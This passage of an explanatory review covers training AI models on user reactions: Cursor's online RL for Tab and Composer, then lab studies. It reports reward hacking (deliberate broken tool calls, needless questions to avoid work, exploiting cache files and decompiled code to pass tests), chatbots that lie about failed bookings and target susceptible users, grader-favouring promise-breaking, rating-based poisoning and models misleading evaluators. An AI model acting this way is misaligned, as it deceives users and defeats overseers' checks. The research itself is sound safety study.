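Programmers' reactions to code are more informative than a week of engagement with a chat character, which shows that people kept talking but not whether the conversation did them any good. Programmers have a task to finish and can run the code to see if it works. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has used these reactions to retrain two models. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Composer is an agent that takes on whole tasks, reading and editing files and running commands. The editor was renamed Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

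All the figures on live use come from Cursor itself, and nobody outside the company can check them against its logs.

### When Tab should show nothing

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, handling more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a good model must also make no suggestion at times, because the code often doesn't show what the programmer will do next and a wrong suggestion breaks their concentration.

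One solution is a separate filter. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had one by 2022. It calculated a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15 percent. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to make the decision. In a simplified version of its rule, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

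$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 20 percent chance loses 0.05 on average, so the model should show nothing. At 25 percent, showing the suggestion and showing nothing earn the same on average.

The same construction works for any threshold $\tau$. The reward for acceptance is $1-\tau$ and the penalty for rejection is $\tau$, which gives

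$$(1-\tau)\,p - \tau\,(1-p) = p - \tau$$

Users' reactions determine $p$, but Cursor chooses the threshold $\tau$, and so decides on their behalf how many unwanted suggestions one useful suggestion is worth. That number is three at a threshold of 25 percent and nine at 10 percent.

Simpler rewards would teach the model to suggest too much or too little. If Cursor counted only accepted suggestions, the model would do best by always showing something, since rejected suggestions would carry no penalty. If Cursor rewarded the accept rate alone, the model would do best by offering only near-certainties, such as a closing bracket. The threshold rule avoids both problems, but it still favours easy suggestions. A bracket that users accept 95 percent of the time earns an average reward of 0.70, while a ten-line edit that they accept 40 percent of the time earns 0.15. Cursor's actual reward also accounts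 for the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code, but the company has not published the formula.

### Learning from the latest version's suggestions

Tab learns through a policy gradient method, which lets the model vary its behaviour at random and makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Let $s$ be the state of the user's code, $a$ the model's action (a particular suggestion or none), $R$ the reward and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The policy gradient theorem says that average reward $J$ rises fastest in the direction

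$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Training pushes the probability of each logged action up if its reward was positive and down if it was negative, in proportion to the size of the reward.

Suppose the model shows a suggestion with probability $q = \sigma(z)$ and otherwise shows nothing. If users accept the suggestion with probability $p$, the slope of the average reward with respect to $z$ is $q(1-q)(p-\tau)$. With $q$ at 0.5 and $\tau$ at 0.25, the slope is 0.0375 for a suggestion that users accept 40 percent of the time and −0.0125 for one they accept 20 percent of the time, so training makes the model show the first more often and the second less often. Training doesn't require either acceptance rate as an input, because the rewards of 0.75 for each accepted suggestion and −0.25 for each rejected one average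 to $p-\tau$.

The formula averages over actions chosen by the current model, so the method needs on-policy data. If the previous version showed a poor suggestion half the time and the new version shows it a tenth of the time, the old logs contain that suggestion five times too often. A developer can correct for this by weighting the old examples, with a weight of one fifth for this suggestion, but the correction becomes erratic when the two versions differ greatly. Weighting also can't supply reactions to suggestions that the old version never made.

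Cursor releases each new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions before the next training step. This took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for about 25 to 33 million requests at average traffic. Meta's character team also gained from newer prompts, but its releases were weeks or months apart.

Tab also gets feedback on every suggestion it shows, because not accepting a suggestion counts as rejecting it. This makes its feedback more complete than hearts and thumbs ratings, which most users never leave. Users decide quickly, though, and may accept code that turns out to be wrong.

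### Fewer interruptions, about as many accepted edits

The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28 percent higher. Multiplying the two changes gives $0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent. Cursor does not give the original accept rate. If it was 30 percent, the change for every 1,000 suggestions from the old model would look like this:

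| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |
| Total reward under the simplified rule | 50 | 106 |

The total reward more than doubles, and nearly all of the increase comes from fewer rejections. That helps programmers whom the editor interrupts all day, but it does not mean that Tab wrote much more useful code. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error, explain how they compared the two models, or report how many accepted edits users later deleted.

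### Composer's five-hour cycle

An agent's work is harder to score than a single suggestion, because users may change their minds after trying the result. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its Composer model on users' reactions. The editor records what users do with Composer's work. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts the reactions into rewards, and adjusts all of the model's parameters. It then runs the new checkpoint through its own tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

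The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users could get several new versions in a day. This speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues expected older data to increase the risk of overoptimisation. They also found the reward so noisy that each step needed a large batch of data.

Tests before release can catch a sudden decline more easily than a gradual one. If each checkpoint lost a tenth of a point and Cursor compared it only with the one before, no single drop would look alarming, but the model would lose more than 3 points in a week. Comparing every new version with a fixed older one would reveal the gradual decline.

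Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, among people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

If these are relative changes, the first two are modest. For example, if 80 in 100 edits stayed before, about 82 would stay now, and if 10 in 100 replies drew a complaint before, 9.7 would now. Cursor gives neither the starting rates nor margins of error. It also doesn't explain how it detects dissatisfaction. Detecting it can be difficult, since the classifier in Google's study of developers tended to mistake pasted error logs for anger.

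A kept edit is better evidence than an accepted suggestion because the user has had time to run the code. But a model that avoids difficult edits will have a higher share of its edits kept without being more useful, so reports of that share need to include the number of edits attempted.

The measured improvements may also overlap with what the training rewarded. Cursor has not published its full reward, but ZenML, a software company that summarised a discussion among Cursor's team, lists several candidates: whether users accept edits, whether the code stays, whether they switch to another model, and whether they stop using the product. The team was wary of thumbs ratings because the people who give them may not be typical users. If kept edits were part of the reward, the A/B test shows that training can increase the behaviour it rewards, as Meta's test did with hearts. Kept edits are a more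 useful target than hearts, but an independent measure, such as how often the code later needed repair, would still help.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Jackson and colleagues describe two reward hacks in unusual detail. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid being penalized for the failure.

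In a policy gradient, a discarded example has the same effect as a reward of 0. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1:

| Chance of success | Average reward for a real attempt | Broken call, if discarded | Broken call, if counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

The model does better by making a real attempt on the easier task under either rule, but on the harder task it does better by making a broken call, as long as Cursor discards it. Cursor removed this advantage by including broken calls as negative examples.

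Training could produce the broken calls without any plan by the agent, though Jackson's team describes them as deliberate. Agents sometimes break a call by accident, and these calls go unpunished. Because most real attempts at hard tasks fail, training makes such attempts less likely, and the broken calls become relatively more common.

In the second hack, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised needless questions. Without intervention, the share of interactions in which Composer edited code would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised, but has not said what it changed.

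Tab's rule also gives 0 for doing nothing. This is right for Tab, because the user did not ask for a suggestion and showing none does little harm. But someone who gives Composer a task has asked for work, so the rule should penalize avoiding it. One possible fix is a small penalty for each question. If a kept edit scored 1 and a reverted one −1, asking a question without penalty would score better on average than editing whenever the edit's chance of success was below 50 percent. A penalty of 0.3 would lower that threshold to 35 percent. But a fixed penalty would also discourage necessary questions, so a better rule would depend on how ambiguous the request was.

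Meta's user signals had the opposite effect and discouraged useful questions. Whether a model asks too much or too little depends on how the reward scores turns before the work is done.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding sessions, but Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has advantages over simulation. A simulator can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully but not the programmer's behavior, and using a model to play the user introduces errors. The researchers concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step between a user's action and the final reward may contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code will object, so each attempted hack helps reveal a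 flaw to fix.

Composer's later training supports their point about simulators. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model being trained must rebuild it, with automatic tests to check the result. The model sometimes took shortcuts that the tests would have rewarded. In one case, it found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the description of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the form in which Java programs run, to reconstruct a missing interface.

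In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake and then tries tricks to earn a better reward. If so, good behaviour in simulated tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, which makes the checks Cursor runs before each live release less reliable.

The evidence that users expose cheating is weaker. Cursor discovered that Composer was asking too many questions by tracking how often it edited code, not from complaints. Users who got broken tool calls presumably noticed that their task had failed, but Cursor's rule discarded those examples. In both cases, the problem was how Cursor converted users' reactions into rewards, since an objection can correct the model only if it affects the reward. Cursor also used automated monitoring, not users, to find the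 shortcuts in its simulated tasks.

Even a perfect record of users' reactions would miss faults that users don't notice in time. When code crashes immediately, the user complains or removes it, and the reward falls. Composer usually got its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But a security flaw may stay hidden for months, and an attacker may be the first to find it. By then, a model updated every five hours would have gone through hundreds of versions.

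Suppose Composer can write a login page in two ways. The safe version works first time in 90 percent of cases. A shorter version works in 93 percent but lets an attacker read the database. If users otherwise keep code that works, training favours the unsafe version unless more than about 3 percent of the users for whom it works spot the flaw and remove the code before Cursor calculates the reward. Few users are likely to check a working page that closely. A simulator with a security scanner could penalise the flaw every time.

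Cursor's argument therefore holds best for failures that users notice quickly, such as code that doesn't run, unwanted edits and slow replies. For hidden bugs and security flaws, real users may be a worse check than well-designed tests. The team also claims that raising a reward that truly captures what users want must improve the model. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that an hour of reactions can capture what a programmer wants from code that will run for years.

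### Later models and longer tasks

Cursor has since put much of its effort into better simulations. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained Composer 2 in copies of real Cursor sessions with the same tools. It also had the model attempt each problem several times, which live use rarely allows, and compared the attempts.

The company also trained the model on behaviour that a correctness test would miss, rewarding coding style and communication and penalising habits such as leaving its to-do lists unfinished. When the model began to put long passages of reasoning into code comments, or to do everything through the command line, the team added rewards to stop it. Its evaluations now include one for how the model handles ambiguous requests and another for questions it should answer without editing any code. Together, they test whether the model asks too much or edits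 too eagerly.

Cursor also penalised effort in a way meant to match users' patience:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k\,(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ combines the amount of text the model writes and reads with the number of tool calls and turns, while $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. If $k$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.5, a little extra effort is penalized ten times as much at the start of a task as when $x$ has reached 99. The model therefore learns to finish easy requests quickly without giving up on hard ones.

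In long tasks, it is hard to tell which actions helped or hurt the result. One invalid tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore trained Composer 2.5 with hints, much as OpenClaw-RL does, but placed each hint at the point of the mistake. When the model called a tool that wasn't available, for example, the hint was a list of the available tools. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

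SpaceX has completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5, the successor to Composer 2.5, partly on trillions of tokens of data from Cursor users' work with code and software tools. Training on such data teaches a model to predict what developers and agents do, rather than rewarding it for pleasing them. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a wide range of agent tasks and does not mention rewards from live users. Cursor reports that Grok 4.7 had a longer reinforcement learning run, weighted towards problems that take many hours. It is unclear whether the five-hour live cycle continues.

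For longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in only every few hours, making their reactions rarer but clearer, because each would concern a finished piece of work. Some faults may then be easier to detect, since users will probably test a complete feature more thoroughly than a single edit. But an eight-hour task would outlast a five-hour training cycle. Unless Cursor slowed its releases, it would replace the version that began the work before the user reacted, and the feedback would no longer be on-policy.

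### What others have reproduced

No outside team appears to have reproduced either of Cursor's results with real users. The closest attempt for Tab is RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from October 2025. RLinf, a team that makes software for reinforcement learning, modified an open-source coding assistant to report whether users accepted each suggestion within ten seconds. The team had too few users to train on this data, so it had an AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, score completions from 0 to 10 instead.

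The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on about 3,000 Python examples. Its average score on 1,000 other examples rose from 4.5 to 6.9, while a model from the same series with about 20 times as many parameters scored 6.5. This shows that a small model can learn to satisfy an AI judge. The same judge provided both the rewards and the final scores, and no programmer decided whether to keep the code.

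Other researchers have tried to learn from real coding sessions without retraining every few hours. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to predict both users' occasional feedback and 24 features of an agent's behaviour. Those features appear in every session record, so the model can learn even from sessions without user feedback. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, using the model to choose the best of eight attempts beat a random choice by 15.9 points, counting only the problems where the choice could matter. Automatic tests judged success, so the result does not show whether users would have been happier with the chosen attempts.

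Cursor's speed also remains unusual. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, notes that most developers still extract feedback from old logs and use it in a later round of training. Independent tests confirm that Cursor's models are capable. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an index of coding agents from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 67 for the leader, Claude Opus 4.7, and 65 for GPT-5.5. But the index measures the finished product, and Composer 2.5 was trained mostly in simulation, so the score cannot show how much live feedback contributed.

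## Laboratory experiments with feedback that can be gamed

A live product test cannot show how a user would have rated an answer after learning what was wrong with it. In a laboratory, researchers can simulate users, so they know which reactions are mistaken and can check whether training exploits them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports early experiments of this kind on small models. Most used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had already trained to behave safely.

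### Training on simulated thumbs

The chatbot talked to a second language model, which played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The team counted the ten highest-rated of every 160 conversations as thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down. It trained the chatbot on these with KTO, the method for unpaired labels, then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and none appeared twice in a run.

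The situations belonged to four settings, each with a different flaw in the feedback:

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Tempted by gambling, drugs, theft or similar | Support for giving in | To encourage the habit |
| Bookings | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, avoid the subject or discourage the booking |
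| Advice on actions | Unsure whether to try something risky for the first time | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved well in almost every case, though it gave some bad advice and a good deal of political flattery. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme.

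In one booking, a simulated user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* for a parents' anniversary. The assistant asks for the details and sends a request to the booking tool, which returns a database error. The user sees only the chat, and tends to give a low rating if the assistant reports the error. A false confirmation pleases the user, who rates the assistant before they could discover at the theatre that they have no tickets.

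Suppose honest reports have an average rating of 3.5 and false confirmations 8.5, and the untrained model gives a false confirmation 3 percent of the time. About five of 160 conversations would then contain one, and all five would be among the ten thumbs-up, making up half of the praised examples. All ten thumbs-down would go to honest replies. The next version would give more false confirmations, and soon they would receive all ten thumbs-up. These ratings are invented, but the real chatbot also stopped mentioning the error and began to claim that it had made the booking.

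### Singling out two users in a hundred

In these first experiments, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. That is reasonable for bookings, since no user can see the error, but many people in therapy would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Most rated sound advice highly, and the rest rated encouragement highly. The chatbot also received notes about each user, as a commercial chatbot with a memory feature would. The notes described the first kind of user as independent and the second as easily led by the chatbot.

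Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving the others proper advice. An example with invented ratings shows why so small a group is enough. Suppose most users rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 2, while susceptible users rate them 4 and 9:

| Policy | Average rating with 2 percent susceptible |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7.92 |
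| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 8.02 |

Targeting adds only a tenth of a point, but it doesn't lower the chatbot's score with the other users, so training favours it whenever the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the team's post about the work, argues that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share. Even if only one in a thousand users were susceptible, a product with a million rated conversations would have 1,000 from them.

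The chatbot could learn to target gullible users without being told who they were. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, perhaps because that word had made it more careful. In another version, the opening situations were identical, so the chatbot had to infer each user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with the others.

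### Why average scores and standard tests missed it

A chatbot might misbehave with every susceptible user and no one else. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a random sample of 500 conversations would contain about ten bad ones. An AI judge that wrongly flags 5 percent of good conversations would add about 25 false alarms, and the average would look much the same as before training.

The team also ran two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions that include a hint about what the user believes. In the other, it gives feedback on work the user claims to like or dislike. In the toxicity test, it completes unfinished sentences. None of these prompts describes a susceptible user, and the chatbot trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same as the original model.

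Missing cues only partly explain this, because the chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same too. The one trained to give advice even became less sycophantic by these measures. Whether a chatbot agrees with a wrong quiz answer is evidently a poor measure of whether it will encourage a gambler. The harmful behaviour still carried over to some new situations. For example, the chatbot trained to give advice also lied about bookings, which it had not been trained on.

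A reader of the post suggested running the tests with each user's stored notes included. The team replied that this would take few enough resources to do regularly and would probably catch some of the harmful behaviour, but not all of it.

Asking the chatbot for its reasons didn't reliably expose the problem either. When the team had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one prompt, thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user, and the chatbot concluded that the doctors were wrong. The training had never involved written reasoning, so it hadn't directly rewarded these excuses.

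### Safety data and AI vetoes

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the total. The added data did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the chatbot safer than it was. The safety examples probably taught the chatbot to behave well on similar prompts, while the users' ratings kept shaping how it behaved in therapy conversations.

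The second remedy was an AI veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations selected for training and removed those it judged harmful. The team tried giving it a plain instruction, giving it a list of written principles, and having it score harm from 1 to 5 with a cut-off at 2. A fourth version used vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was best everywhere, and their advantages did not add up when the team combined them.

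In the booking setting, the judge could see the failed tool call, and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deception. The veto stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Such remarks are harmless in most conversations, so the judge often let them through, and the user never learned of the error.

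The failure in therapy and politics is more surprising, because the chatbot became harmful even though the judge removed most of the clearly harmful examples. The team suspects that the chatbot extrapolated from the borderline examples that remained. Suppose replies with harm scores of 0, 1 and 2 earn ratings of 4, 5 and 6, and the judge removes everything above 2. The praised examples will then mostly have a harm score of 2 and the criticised ones a harm score of 0. Training moves the chatbot towards more encouragement, and the data contains no examples that would teach it to stop at 2. If this explanation is right, removing every harmful example is not enough. A developer would also need to make sure that users do not consistently prefer the slightly worse replies among the acceptable ones.

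Another approach is to improve the ratings. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators rate an answer only after seeing a simulation of what happened next. In the theatre booking example, they would rate the assistant after finding that there are no tickets. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, this method served users' interests better than immediate feedback did, and satisfaction stayed high. It depends on a simulator that predicts consequences correctly, which is easier for a missing ticket than for the effects of a year of bad advice.

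### Simulated users and later experiments

All the users in Williams's experiments were simulated, and some of the situations were contrived. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting the team assumed that people who took a risk would enjoy the result and rate the chatbot higher for it. The team took thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels only from the extremes of each batch, so the labels were much cleaner than real ones. Most conversations had one or two exchanges, and attempts to train on conversations of up to ten exchanges were too unstable to show more harm.

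Williams and colleagues reply that the simulations need not represent most people, because a small minority who reward bad behaviour would be enough, and the experiments suggest that a model would learn to identify them during training. They add that repeatedly releasing such chatbots to real users would be costly and possibly unethical. Real people do like agreement, rate answers before the consequences arrive and miss what happens out of sight. These are good reasons to think the behaviour could arise in a product, but they give little indication of how often it would. Williams and colleagues also point out that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on platforms known to tune on user feedback, including Chai's. Those platforms also attract lonely users and had weaker models, so the cases are only suggestive evidence that tuning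 on feedback was to blame.

Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the result was not peculiar to Llama. A later study found a less uniform pattern. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated the therapy, advice and politics settings with 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model came to treat susceptible users than others, and how this varied with the model's size. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that every larger model was worse, and −1 that every larger model was better:

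| Setting | Rank correlation between size and harmful targeting |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Advice on actions | +0.81 |
| Politics | +0.72 |

To find out why therapy was different, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting into the therapy setting one feature at a time. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The pattern came close to that of therapy only after they also stated users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in how the two groups of users wrote. Larger models seem better at acting on an explicit warning, but also at detecting and exploiting a user's desire for approval.

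Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training targeted susceptible users in therapy about as much as the smallest chat models did, so the protection came from safety training, not size alone. Williams's chatbot also had safety training but still learned to exploit users. The training method may explain the difference. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which here compared five replies to the same prompt. A harmful reply with a 3 percent chance of appearing would turn up in only 14 percent of such groups. A batch of 160 conversations would almost certainly contain one, and Williams's method would select it. Training only on the most extreme reactions may therefore undo safety training faster.

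Their results also support the doubts about standard tests. Of seven safety benchmarks, only sycophancy scores were useful for predicting harmful targeting, and they worked well for advice (a correlation of −0.87 between resistance to sycophancy and harmful targeting) but not for therapy. Early behaviour did not predict the outcome either. Three Qwen models all began with no difference between the two kinds of user and ended far apart. The sample is small, however, and all 11 models are now old.

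Similar trade-offs appear outside chat. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models on the reactions of simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media, and found that gains in performance consistently came with more misaligned behaviour.

### Models that follow the grader

In all these experiments, the chatbot exploited whoever gave the feedback. Training might also produce reward-seeking, a more general tendency to aim for a high score from the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, because a model can skip a difficult test out of habit, without representing the grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, which makes reward-seeking hard to detect.

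They therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The measure is the difference between the copies:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{single} \mid \text{grader wants single, users want double}) - P(\text{single} \mid \text{grader wants double, users want single})$$

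A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents need to describe these preferences as conflicting, because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might treat them as the users' too. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but models often recognise such a prompt as a test.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps in comparisons without the grader changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anyone's wishes.

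They also tested a choice that matters more than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, gives the results:

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
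|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. In the 9 percent condition, the model mostly kept its promise even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. This good conduct could disappear if the model decided that nobody was scoring honesty any more.

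The method passed a check on models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The trend in o3 is less certain. The rise was clear in two of the four main coding tests, but the results were mixed in the other two. The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly short tasks.

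The grader in the o3 documents scored code automatically, so the results apply more directly to coding agents than to companion chatbots tuned on users' heart or thumb ratings. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on habits that please users in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. They recommend auditing checkpoints throughout training, because a reward-seeking model may do well on any final evaluation it recognises as a test.

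### Planting false content through ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied a user who was trying to corrupt the chatbot, unlike Williams's simulated users. The attacker could only send messages and rate the replies. They assumed that the developer trains on users' ratings without filtering out attacks, and tested open models with 7 billion parameters. In most experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples.

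The attack's success depended on what the attacker wanted to plant. When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it picked the false one 5 percent of the time before the attack and up to 65 percent afterwards. But when the researchers asked open questions about invented facts or fake financial news, the model answered much as it had before. Even in a preliminary test where the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, only 16 percent of open answers contained the false content. An insecure coding habit was far easier to plant and appeared in 60 percent of open coding answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen something a model already does more easily than it can teach the model a new fact.

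Ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the fake financial news 73 percent of the time in multiple-choice tests, up from 34 percent. As with susceptible users, the number of malicious examples seems to matter more than their share of the data. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

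The researchers contacted major developers and called for auditing and filtering of user feedback. If other users' feedback does not dilute an attack, limiting how much each account can contribute is a better defence than adding users. With a limit of three training examples per account, an attacker who needed 100 would have to control 34 accounts. Removing near-duplicate prompts, as Meta's character team does, would make repeated attempts less useful. A developer could also ignore ratings of replies that mostly repeat the user's own words. Scanning code written by each new checkpoint for security flaws would address the attack that worked best. Hillel and colleagues did not test these defences and could not examine whatever safeguards commercial developers already use.

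## Experiments on whether people's ratings track their interests

Unlike Williams's simulations, an experiment with real people needs an independent way to tell whether a rating is mistaken, such as a known correct answer, a later outcome or a second judgment from the same person. Such experiments have found that ratings can mislead because people may be unable to tell whether an answer is right, may enjoy advice that harms them, or may later change their minds about the answer.

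### Answers that people cannot check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. It used models with 7 billion parameters and two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether the model's program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators were paid more for correct judgments.

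The team trained the reading model with two rewards, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The table compares verdicts on 250 questions per task before and after training.

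| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reading reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and used the full three minutes on each argument, so they were not trying less hard. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed.

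Approval therefore became weaker evidence of correctness. Suppose half of all programs are right and evaluators approve 80 percent of those. If $f$ is the share of wrong programs they approve, the chance that an approved program is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 f}$$

With the measured values of $f$, this falls from 73 percent before training to 63 percent after it.

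The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the reward covered only easy tests. The result with Arena votes is more worrying because developers train on such votes. Both models are small and now old, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

Wen and colleagues also tried using true correctness as the reward. The model then got more answers right, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34. An answer to a reading question counted as correct if it agreed with a panel of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. Few of the questions that people ask a chatbot come with such tests or a panel's answer.

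Ratings still carried some information. Evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated with true correctness at 0.49 and with other evaluators' verdicts at 0.63. When programmers re-judged BigCodeArena votes, they agreed with most of them.

### Advice that flatters

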